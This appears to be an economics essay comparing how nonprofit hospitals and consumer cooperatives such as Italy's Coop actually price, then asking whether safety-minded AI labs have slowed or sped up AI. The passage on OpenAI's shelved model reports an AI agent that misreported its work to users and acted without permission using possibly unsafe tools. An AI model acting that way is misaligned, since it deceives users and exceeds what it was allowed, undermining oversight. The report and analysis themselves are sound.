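In *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits*, Capps, Carlton and David (2020) used detailed California data to study how hospitals respond to gaining market power. They found no evidence that nonprofit hospitals increased charity care or unprofitable services more than for-profit hospitals did. Nonprofits may still give more charity care in all markets, but the finding removes the main reason for treating their mergers leniently, which is that they might spend the extra money from higher prices on the poor.

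American tax law requires nonprofit hospitals to benefit their communities in return for tax exemption, but a hospital can meet this requirement without lowering its price to anyone. Regulators once understood the requirement as free or cheap care for patients who could not pay. The current definition is much broader and oversight is limited, as Nikpay (2016) notes in *Competition and Charity*, so hospitals largely decide for themselves how much to spend and on what.

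Nonprofit hospitals also respond to whether their rivals are for-profit. In *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, Horwitz and Nichols compared markets with different shares of for-profit hospitals. The services nonprofits offered varied with that share, but their operating margins did not. They thought the results best fit hospitals that maximize their own output, which is closer to Newhouse's theory than to profit maximization.

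Nonprofit hospitals differ from profit maximizers in scale, staffing and services, roughly as the theories of concern for output suggest. But their prices differ little or not at all, and price is what antitrust authorities care about most. These findings can both be true because a hospital that values output and quality needs money to pay for them, and it may raise that money by charging insurers as much as the market allows.

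### Why customers would own a shop

A consumer cooperative has a more direct reason to keep prices low, because its customers own it. General stores in small American towns in the nineteenth century often faced little or no competition, and their customers sometimes bought or founded a store to avoid monopoly prices. If a shop charges a dollar for something that cost it 80 cents, an outside owner gains 20 cents, but customers who own the shop are only paying the 20 cents to themselves. Some of them also buy less than they would have at 80 cents.

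The interest of a consumer cooperative's members is its profit plus their own consumer surplus. If every customer is a member, the cooperative puts a weight of 1 on its customers' surplus. In the two-firm quantity example, a firm that puts weight θ on its own customers' surplus sells 1/(3 − 2θ) when its rival maximizes profit. A cooperative with θ = 1 would therefore sell 1, supplying the whole market at cost.

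If members make only half of the shop's purchases and everyone pays the same price, the weight is 1/2 and the cooperative sells 1/2, as a Stackelberg leader would. These members therefore get low prices and the highest profit that any firm could earn against that rival. As more customers join, still lower prices serve the members best, and the profit shrinks.

Cooperatives can also return profit to members in proportion to their purchases. A member who pays a dollar and later gets 20 cents back has paid 80 cents, and if the refund is predictable, will buy as much as at a price of 80 cents. Marini and Zevi (2011) model such cooperatives in *'Just one of us'* and find that the presence of these cooperatives in an oligopoly can raise the industry's output and total welfare.

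### Whether a cooperative disciplines its rivals

Supporters often claim that cooperatives benefit even people who never use them, because rivals have to match their prices. *In Medio Stat Virtus* (Fedele and Depedri, 2016) uses a model to show when this holds. In the model, two providers of a social service, such as nurseries, are at opposite ends of a street, and users live along it. Each user pays the price plus travel costs. One provider may be a social enterprise, which maximizes its own users' surplus but must break even.

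The model gives the results below when the service costs 10 to provide, a journey along the whole street costs 4, and everyone values the service enough to buy it.

| | Both seek profit | One is a social enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| First provider's price | 14 | 10 |
| Second provider's price | 14 | 12 |
| First provider's share of users | 50% | 75% |
| Total profit per user | 4.00 | 0.50 |

The profit-seeking provider cuts its price by 2, half as much as the social enterprise, so the users who stay with it benefit too. On average, users gain 3.25 each after travel costs. But profits fall by 3.50 per user, so total welfare falls slightly. The enterprise is now so cheap that a quarter of all users travel to it even though the other provider is nearer.

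If travel is so expensive that some people go without the service, however, a social enterprise that charges only its cost reaches twice as many users as a profit-seeking provider would in its place, and welfare rises. Fedele and Depedri find that subsidizing social enterprises widens access further but makes welfare more likely to be lower than it would be with only profit-seeking firms.

A concerned firm can also compete on quality. *What if Marketers Put Customers Ahead of Profits?* (Shriver and Srinivasan, 2014) models a firm that maximizes consumer surplus while earning at least a set profit. The firm and a profit-maximizing rival choose quality in turn, then set prices. The table gives consumer surplus as a percentage of what buyers would get in the most efficient market. In the third column, the concerned firm must earn as much as a profit maximizer would in its place, and in the last,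 it only has to break even.

| Cost of quality | Who chooses quality first | Ordinary profit required | Only has to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Concerned firm | 45% | 99% |
| Fixed | Rival | 40% | 52% |
| Rises with sales | Concerned firm | 57% | 94% |
| Rises with sales | Rival | 70% | 94% |

A concerned firm that gives up profit helps buyers in every case. When quality is a fixed cost, such as the design of a product, it helps them far more if it chooses its quality before its rival does. If the rival has already chosen, even a firm that gives up all its profit gives buyers only about half the benefit they could have had.

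Some evidence from credit unions, which are banking cooperatives owned by their depositors and borrowers, fits the claim that cooperatives push their rivals to offer better prices. Robert Feinberg (2001) found that banks in small American markets charged lower rates on consumer loans where credit unions had a larger share. Robert and Joanne Tokle (2000) found that banks in Idaho and Montana paid more on deposits where they faced more competition from credit unions.

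Credit unions' effect on banks may not come from their concern for members, since any additional competitor could have the same effect, even one that sought only profit. American credit unions also pay no federal income tax on their earnings, which lets them offer better rates without extra effort. A cooperative that knows its members well may also make fewer bad loans.

### Italy's largest supermarket chain

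Coop is a network of more than a hundred Italian consumer cooperatives that share a brand and a strategy. It has over eight million members and makes about a fifth of Italy's supermarket sales. The charter of its largest cooperative promises good products at the best possible prices, for members and non-members alike. *The Competitive Conduct of Consumer Cooperatives* (Duarte, Magnolfi and Roncoroni, 2025) tests whether Coop keeps this promise. An earlier version, in Duarte Filho's dissertation, gives the method and figures in detail.

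The researchers used data on supermarkets in central and northern Italy for seven years between 2000 and 2013, with prices for a sample of stores in more than 50 cities. In a simple comparison that allowed for store type and location, Coop's prices were 0.9 per cent lower than those of other chains. But stores in markets where only one firm ran large supermarkets charged about 1 per cent more than stores elsewhere, and it made no clear difference whether that firm was Coop.

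The researchers estimated how readily shoppers switch stores when prices change. From this they calculated the markup over cost that would maximize each chain's profit in each market. A chain that puts a weight θ on consumer surplus would add only a share 1 − θ of that markup, so weak competition would raise its prices less than an ordinary chain's. They looked for this pattern using differences in competition that should not affect a store's running costs, such as the number of rival stores nearby and Coop's historical ties to local politicians.

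They compared weights on consumers of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and rejected all but 0. When they estimated the markup directly, Coop's was 101 per cent of the profit-maximizing markup, with a standard error of 7 points. The implied costs also support a weight of 0. If Coop put full weight on consumers, its unit costs would have to be 15 per cent above its competitors' average, even though it buys goods through the same purchasing groups and often hires managers from those firms.

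The next table shows what would have happened in 2013 if Coop had cared about consumers, compared with the prices of a profit maximizer.

| Coop's weight on consumers | Coop's prices | Rivals' prices | Consumers' yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −3.9% | −0.1% | €0.4 billion |
| 0.5 | −7.8% | −0.1% | €0.9 billion |
| 0.75 | −12.0% | −0.2% | €1.5 billion |
| 1 | −18.5% | −0.3% | €3.1 billion |

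Even if Coop had cut its prices by 18.5 per cent, other chains' prices would have moved by only 0.3 per cent, because few shoppers switch between supermarkets. In the earlier example of two price-setting firms, the rival cut its price by a quarter as much as the concerned firm did. A concerned supermarket could therefore help its own customers a lot, but would have little effect on what other shoppers pay.

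### Other explanations for Coop's prices

Duarte Filho considers whether Coop serves consumers in ways that its shelf prices do not show. Its member discounts came to 0.9 per cent of the cost of a basket, while free loyalty schemes gave 1.8 per cent at Carrefour and 1.9 per cent at Esselunga. Coop did not locate in areas with more expensive commercial property, after accounting for region, which is evidence against the idea that it charges more to cover the high fixed costs of stores in places other chains avoid. Shoppers also did not seem to find its stores more attractive than those of its largest competitors, as they might if Coop offered better quality.

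A more serious possibility is that a cooperative needs to earn profits now to build stores later, because it cannot raise money by selling shares to investors. Duarte Filho shows that a cooperative which maximized consumer surplus while meeting a profit target would follow the same pricing rule as one that weighed consumer surplus against profit. A higher target is equivalent to less weight on consumers. Coop's prices fit this explanation only if its target was about the most profit it could earn, in which case it would price almost as if it had no concern for consumers.

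The most likely explanation is that members do not control the managers. Each member has one vote, but usually fewer than 1 per cent use it. Most of the cooperatives restrict members' ability to nominate their own board candidates, and managers stay for a long time. The large cooperatives paid no dividends to members during the period, so members had little direct interest in profit. Beatrice and Sidney Webb, early writers on the cooperative movement, feared this kind of "degeneration" more than a century ago. Managers who wanted only profit would also have had no strategic reason to adopt social concern, because supermarkets compete on price.

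Coop's privileges complicate the comparison further. It paid about 0.7 per cent of its revenue in tax, while Esselunga, its largest for-profit competitor, paid 2 per cent. Duarte Filho puts the difference at €114 million a year. Coop can also take deposits from its members without meeting a bank's capital requirements, which was worth roughly another €201 million. These advantages help Coop survive and expand, so its size does not show that customers prefer its conduct. Its political ties have also made it harder for rivals to open stores in some areas, which gives it more market power.

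Italy might reasonably grant Coop its tax and deposit advantages if consumers got as much back. A weight of only 0.1 on consumer surplus would produce gains equal to the tax advantage, and a weight of 0.22 would match both. The direct estimate of Coop's markup rules out a weight of 0.22 but is not precise enough to rule out 0.1, so Coop might conceivably repay its tax break through lower prices.

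### When a purpose does show in conduct

Coop's result does not extend to every firm with a social purpose. Shriver and Srinivasan report a 2013 study of two firms in Singapore's milk market, in which Park estimated that one firm weighed consumer surplus and profit in a ratio of 1 to 7, or a θ of about 0.14. In the models, a weight that large noticeably changes how a firm competes, though it is far below what a charter that put customers first would suggest.

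Worker-owned firms seem to serve their owners' interests more closely. Delbono and Reggiani, in *Cooperative firms and the crisis*, studied a large group of Italian production cooperatives between 1994 and 2011 and found that the cooperatives kept employment steadier than other firms did when demand changed. American research cited by Duarte Filho found that when the price of their product changed, worker cooperatives were more likely than ordinary firms to adjust wages and less likely to adjust jobs. Workers see their managers every day and have a lot to lose, so they have much more reason to attend a meeting than a shopper whose share is worth less than $30.

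How a firm pays its managers may also indicate what they pursue. *Optimal Compensation Structure in Consumer Cooperatives under Mixed Oligopoly* (Kopel and Marini, 2012) finds that, under price competition, a cooperative does best to pay its manager a flat salary while its profit-seeking rival pays large bonuses. If a cooperative rewarded its managers for profit, outsiders would have reason to doubt that it pursued the purpose stated in its charter.

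Focusing closely on a social purpose can cause problems for a firm. Under the Affordable Care Act, the American government lent money to 23 new health insurers owned by their customers. To keep the insurers friendly to consumers, officials made sure that their boards consisted mostly of activists. Many of the managers had little experience and priced their plans too low, and only a few of the insurers are still in business. The insurers behaved much as their stated purpose suggested they would, but most did not last long enough for customers to benefit.

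Serving customers faithfully can also harm people who are not customers. Abrardi, Colombo and Mori compare ownership by consumers and by investors when production affects outsiders. They find that the case for investor ownership depends on whether investors and outsiders want the same thing, not just on whether consumers and outsiders conflict. If a factory pollutes its surroundings, its neighbours want it to produce less, and investors with market power also want to limit output to keep the price up. A cooperative that served its members perfectly would produce more.

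## Whether safety-minded labs have slowed or sped up AI

Nonprofit hospitals and cooperatives often price much as ordinary firms do, despite their charters. Anthropic and OpenAI also state a public purpose, and critics dispute both their motives and their effect on the speed of AI development. Both companies build advanced AI while saying it could be catastrophic. They have withheld or delayed some models and given up some revenue for safety, but they have also kept making their models more capable rapidly. Nobody knows whether AI would have advanced more slowly without them.

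### The race to the top

Dario Amodei defends working at the frontier on the premise that the risks of AI depend on how people build it. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon, for example, depends on the safeguards its developer adds. Amodei therefore rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He and his co-founders started Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could reduce the risk from every developer's models below what it would be without that company. He calls this the race to the top.

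Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and detailed analyses of the risks help the public oversee the industry. Amodei emphasizes hiring most. Many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This works even if rivals do not share Anthropic's concern, as long as they want to hire the same people. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

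A leading company has more influence on others, but Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could therefore set an example from just behind the leader, and that by competing for the lead it draws other labs into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate, so he sees little benefit to offset the acceleration. He also suspects that some recruits say they were attracted by whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would mislead other companies about what attracts talent.

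Anthropic has been less willing to concede the point elsewhere. After the White House Accord in September 2026, it said that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, who scrutinizes AI companies over safety, listed the remark among his complaints about Anthropic, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled that episode better.

### The case for leaving

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped found modern deep learning, makes that case to the researchers he trained and those who built on his work. He argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main goal of shipping the next model. Chief executives, he says, answer to shareholders and believe they are in a race, and each American company thinks it must win because only it would use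 the technology morally. Bengio rejects this argument because he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely.

Bengio's view of competition is close to Becker's. At a 2026 summit in Copenhagen, he said that even when people of goodwill lead a company, "it's a question of survival", and a company that acts differently from the others will disappear (CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*). He grants that staff inside the labs have more information and resources than outsiders. His alternative is LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

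Some staff had already left. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on the labs, rather than fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He gave up his equity, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, which makes his decision hard to attribute to self-interest.

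In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition leads every frontier company to invest too little in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. Many of his former colleagues believe that if Anthropic stopped, less conscientious people would take its place. Benton thinks that merely holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win. He left to join METR, the nonprofit evaluator.

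Neither company immediately answered Coxon's charge, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his call for slower progress.

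Bengio's advice relies on the same pressure as Amodei's hiring story. If recruits can make a practice attractive to other companies by citing it, staff can make a practice harder to keep by resigning over it. But the effect on speed depends on which staff leave. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities, so his departure reduced the effort going into capabilities. When safety researchers leave, the lab may move just as fast, with fewer people to object.

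### What the labs have held back

The clearest recent case of restraint is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing long tasks without help, but did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. It also kept going without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that development should be safe inside the company as well as after release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

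A company that wanted only profit would have had some of the same reasons to withhold the model, since few businesses want to buy an agent that lies to them and exceeds its instructions. The delay was also short. OpenAI moved on to models it expected to be even more capable and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A lab that withholds a model from customers loses sales, but it slows the advance of AI capabilities only if it also trains its next model later or does less research in the meantime.

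Anthropic had trained a version of Claude by the spring of 2022, but it used the model for safety research and did not release it until March 2023, after the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. In the meantime, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and set off the commercial race. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed that race by a few months but did not prevent it.

When Calvin published his complaints in October 2026, Amodei answered with a list of choices that had cost Anthropic money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes the exchange. Amodei's examples include:

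- support for SB 53, a Californian law on AI safety, when regulation was unpopular
- strict filters against biological misuse
- a delay to the Mythos model
- a refusal to sell to companies based in China
- a gift of 5 per cent of the company's stock to a public benefit fund

Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The choices are fairly good evidence that the company values something besides profit, but most of them are weak evidence about whether it has slowed or sped up AI. A filter that turns away some users does not make the next model weaker. Giving away stock is like giving away profit in the earlier models, which left a firm's reasons to compete unchanged, and the fund gains when the share price rises. Of these choices, the delay to Mythos comes closest to slowing down.

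Embedded evaluators do not slow a lab directly either, but they provide one of the better examples of a rival following Anthropic's lead. Within hours of Amodei's commitment to them, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*). Altman named Amodei's proposal in his promise, so he was probably responding to it. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations. But by then OpenAI had also signed the White House Accord, which calls for independent auditors, so it might have admitted outside evaluators anyway.

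The same doubt applies to an older example, Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published frameworks with a similar structure. The essay *Two Anthropics* (2026) points out that large labs under similar regulatory pressure might have developed such frameworks in parallel. It adds that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it competes more strongly for revenue and contracts.

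### What has sped AI up

Founders who worried about an existing lab have repeatedly created another one. OpenAI began as an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start a company that presented itself as more responsible. How much a new lab speeds up AI depends on where its people and money come from. In the simple research race described earlier, if two labs each succeed at a rate of 0.5 a year, the first discovery takes a year on average. A third lab like them would cut the average to eight months. If the third lab instead took its researchers from the first two, and they were no more productive after moving, the average would stay at a year. A new lab may also attract investors who would not have funded the others, and give its rivals a reason to hurry.

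In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise would reduce the number of competitors at the most dangerous moment. But OpenAI, which is still competing with Anthropic, would itself judge whether a rival met these conditions, and a company that considers itself the most careful will seldom find that one does.

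Anthropic has also dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) describes this as the removal of a pledge to halt development. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops alone is betting that its rival will respond before a disaster, so a lab that takes the danger seriously might reasonably prefer joint pacing to a promise that binds only itself. A lab that wanted to protect its profit would make the same change. Whatever the motive, Anthropic's rivals now have less reason to expect it to stop.

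Calvin also objects to the scale of Anthropic's investment. He cites deals for $500 billion in computing power, a team that designs the company's own chips, and heavy spending on automating AI research, with Claude leading 26 per cent of AI development tasks. Amodei replies that these are ordinary business and predate his call for slower progress. This is a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy but not to the charge of acceleration, because computing power ordered before September will keep speeding up research long afterwards.

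On November 9, two months after that call, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. It scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and beat OpenAI's previous record of 169 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, November 2026). The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points represent about four months of progress. The release is consistent with Amodei's proposal, which was for limits that would bind the whole industry, but it suggests that Anthropic was unwilling to give up the lead while it waited for others to agree.

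Epoch AI reported on November 17 that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new score. OpenAI could not have built that model in response to Anthropic's release a week earlier, so the two labs must already have been advancing at a similar pace. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* raises the possibility that Anthropic does not speed up AI at all, because several other organizations are racing anyway. But according to the same post, Anthropic probably cannot gain much of a lead over more dangerous developers. Without a lead, its work at the frontier would also do less for safety.

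### A company with public shareholders

Anthropic's stock market listing may change what it pursues. On November 19 it sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Two months earlier, Karpf had pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow. The company was also preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that kept the labs in the same order might suit Anthropic as the leader, but investors who paid for rapid growth would lose from a long one.

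The prospectus acknowledges existential risks from AI (Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*), so buyers of the shares had some warning, but public investors will probably still push the company harder towards growth. That pressure threatens the company's concern about harm more than its concern for users, because concern for users raises sales. Staff who own shares now also see how each delay affects their own wealth.

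Delaware law has a slight opposite effect, because the listing makes it easier for stockholders to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against Anthropic's stated purpose. Stockholders need 2 per cent of the shares to sue in a private company, but shares worth $2 million are enough in a listed one. At the offer price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares, which a small group of mission-minded investors could afford. Investors who thought the directors cared too little about profit could use the same right, and the board's wide discretion would limit both groups.

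### The missing comparison

Amodei claims that Anthropic has made the risk from AI lower than it would otherwise have been, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful, more capable, or both. Investors might have backed a less cautious lab or put less money into AI. Comparing the industry before and after Anthropic's founding in 2021 doesn't isolate its effect, because chips, methods and customers also changed.

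People who agree on everything Anthropic has done, including how much it has sped up AI, can still disagree about whether it has made the world safer, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. In Gan's racing scenario, a month's delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points. If Anthropic had brought the frontier forward by a month, its influence on other labs' safety would have to lower the risk by about 2 points to make up for it. If the risk were 10 per cent and each year of delay removed a tenth of it, a reduction of less than 0.1 points would be enough.

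The labs' motives are just as hard to infer from their conduct. A lab would buy computing power, automate research and release strong models whether it wanted AI's benefits soon, feared a careless rival or wanted profit. Restraint is ambiguous too, because a lab with any of these motives would withhold an unreliable product, and any lab in the lead might welcome limits on its competitors.

Some critics think AI companies warn about extinction to raise their own value. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the labs' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no stake in the industry are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similar disaster. This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere. But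 in Tan's model, a lab that sincerely fears catastrophe and thinks itself more careful than its rival has more reason to hurry, so sincerity alone does not show whether the fear slows labs down or speeds them up.

### Observations that would separate the motives

The motives do predict different responses to certain events. The table shows how a lab with only one of them would react.

| Event | Wants the benefits soon, whoever delivers them | Fears careless rivals | Wants profit |
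|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals visibly slow down | Works harder | Eases off | Eases off |
| A rival proves that it is careful | No change | Eases off | No change |
| A careful rival is close to success | Helps it | Helps it | Keeps competing |
| A valuable use has no paying customers | Pays for it | Ignores it | Ignores it |

The first two rows follow from the simple research race. If an equally fast rival slows down sharply, a lab that only wants the discovery made has more reason to work. A lab that values the benefit only when it wins has less reason to work, as does a lab that wants a commercial prize. If the rival keeps its speed but proves that it would deliver 90 per cent of the benefit, a lab that had expected nothing good from that rival loses about four fifths of its incentive. The value of a commercial prize does not change.

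OpenAI's missed release in October was a small test of the first kind, since its rivals could see that it had shelved a model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 six weeks later, but it had probably begun work on that model long before. A better test would be a longer interruption unrelated to the other labs' plans, such as a court order or a chip supply failure at one company. Researchers could then see whether the others sped up, slowed down or carried on as planned.

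Public release dates would show only part of how labs affect one another, because labs use new models internally first. Benton complains that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Evaluators with an employee's access could check whether a lab keeps using a model it has withheld from customers, and whether it changes its training schedule when a rival releases a model. They could also check whether managers adopt a safety practice after losing recruits to a competitor, which would directly test Amodei's account of hiring. Their findings would show how labs affect one another now, but not what the industry would have done if Anthropic had never existed.
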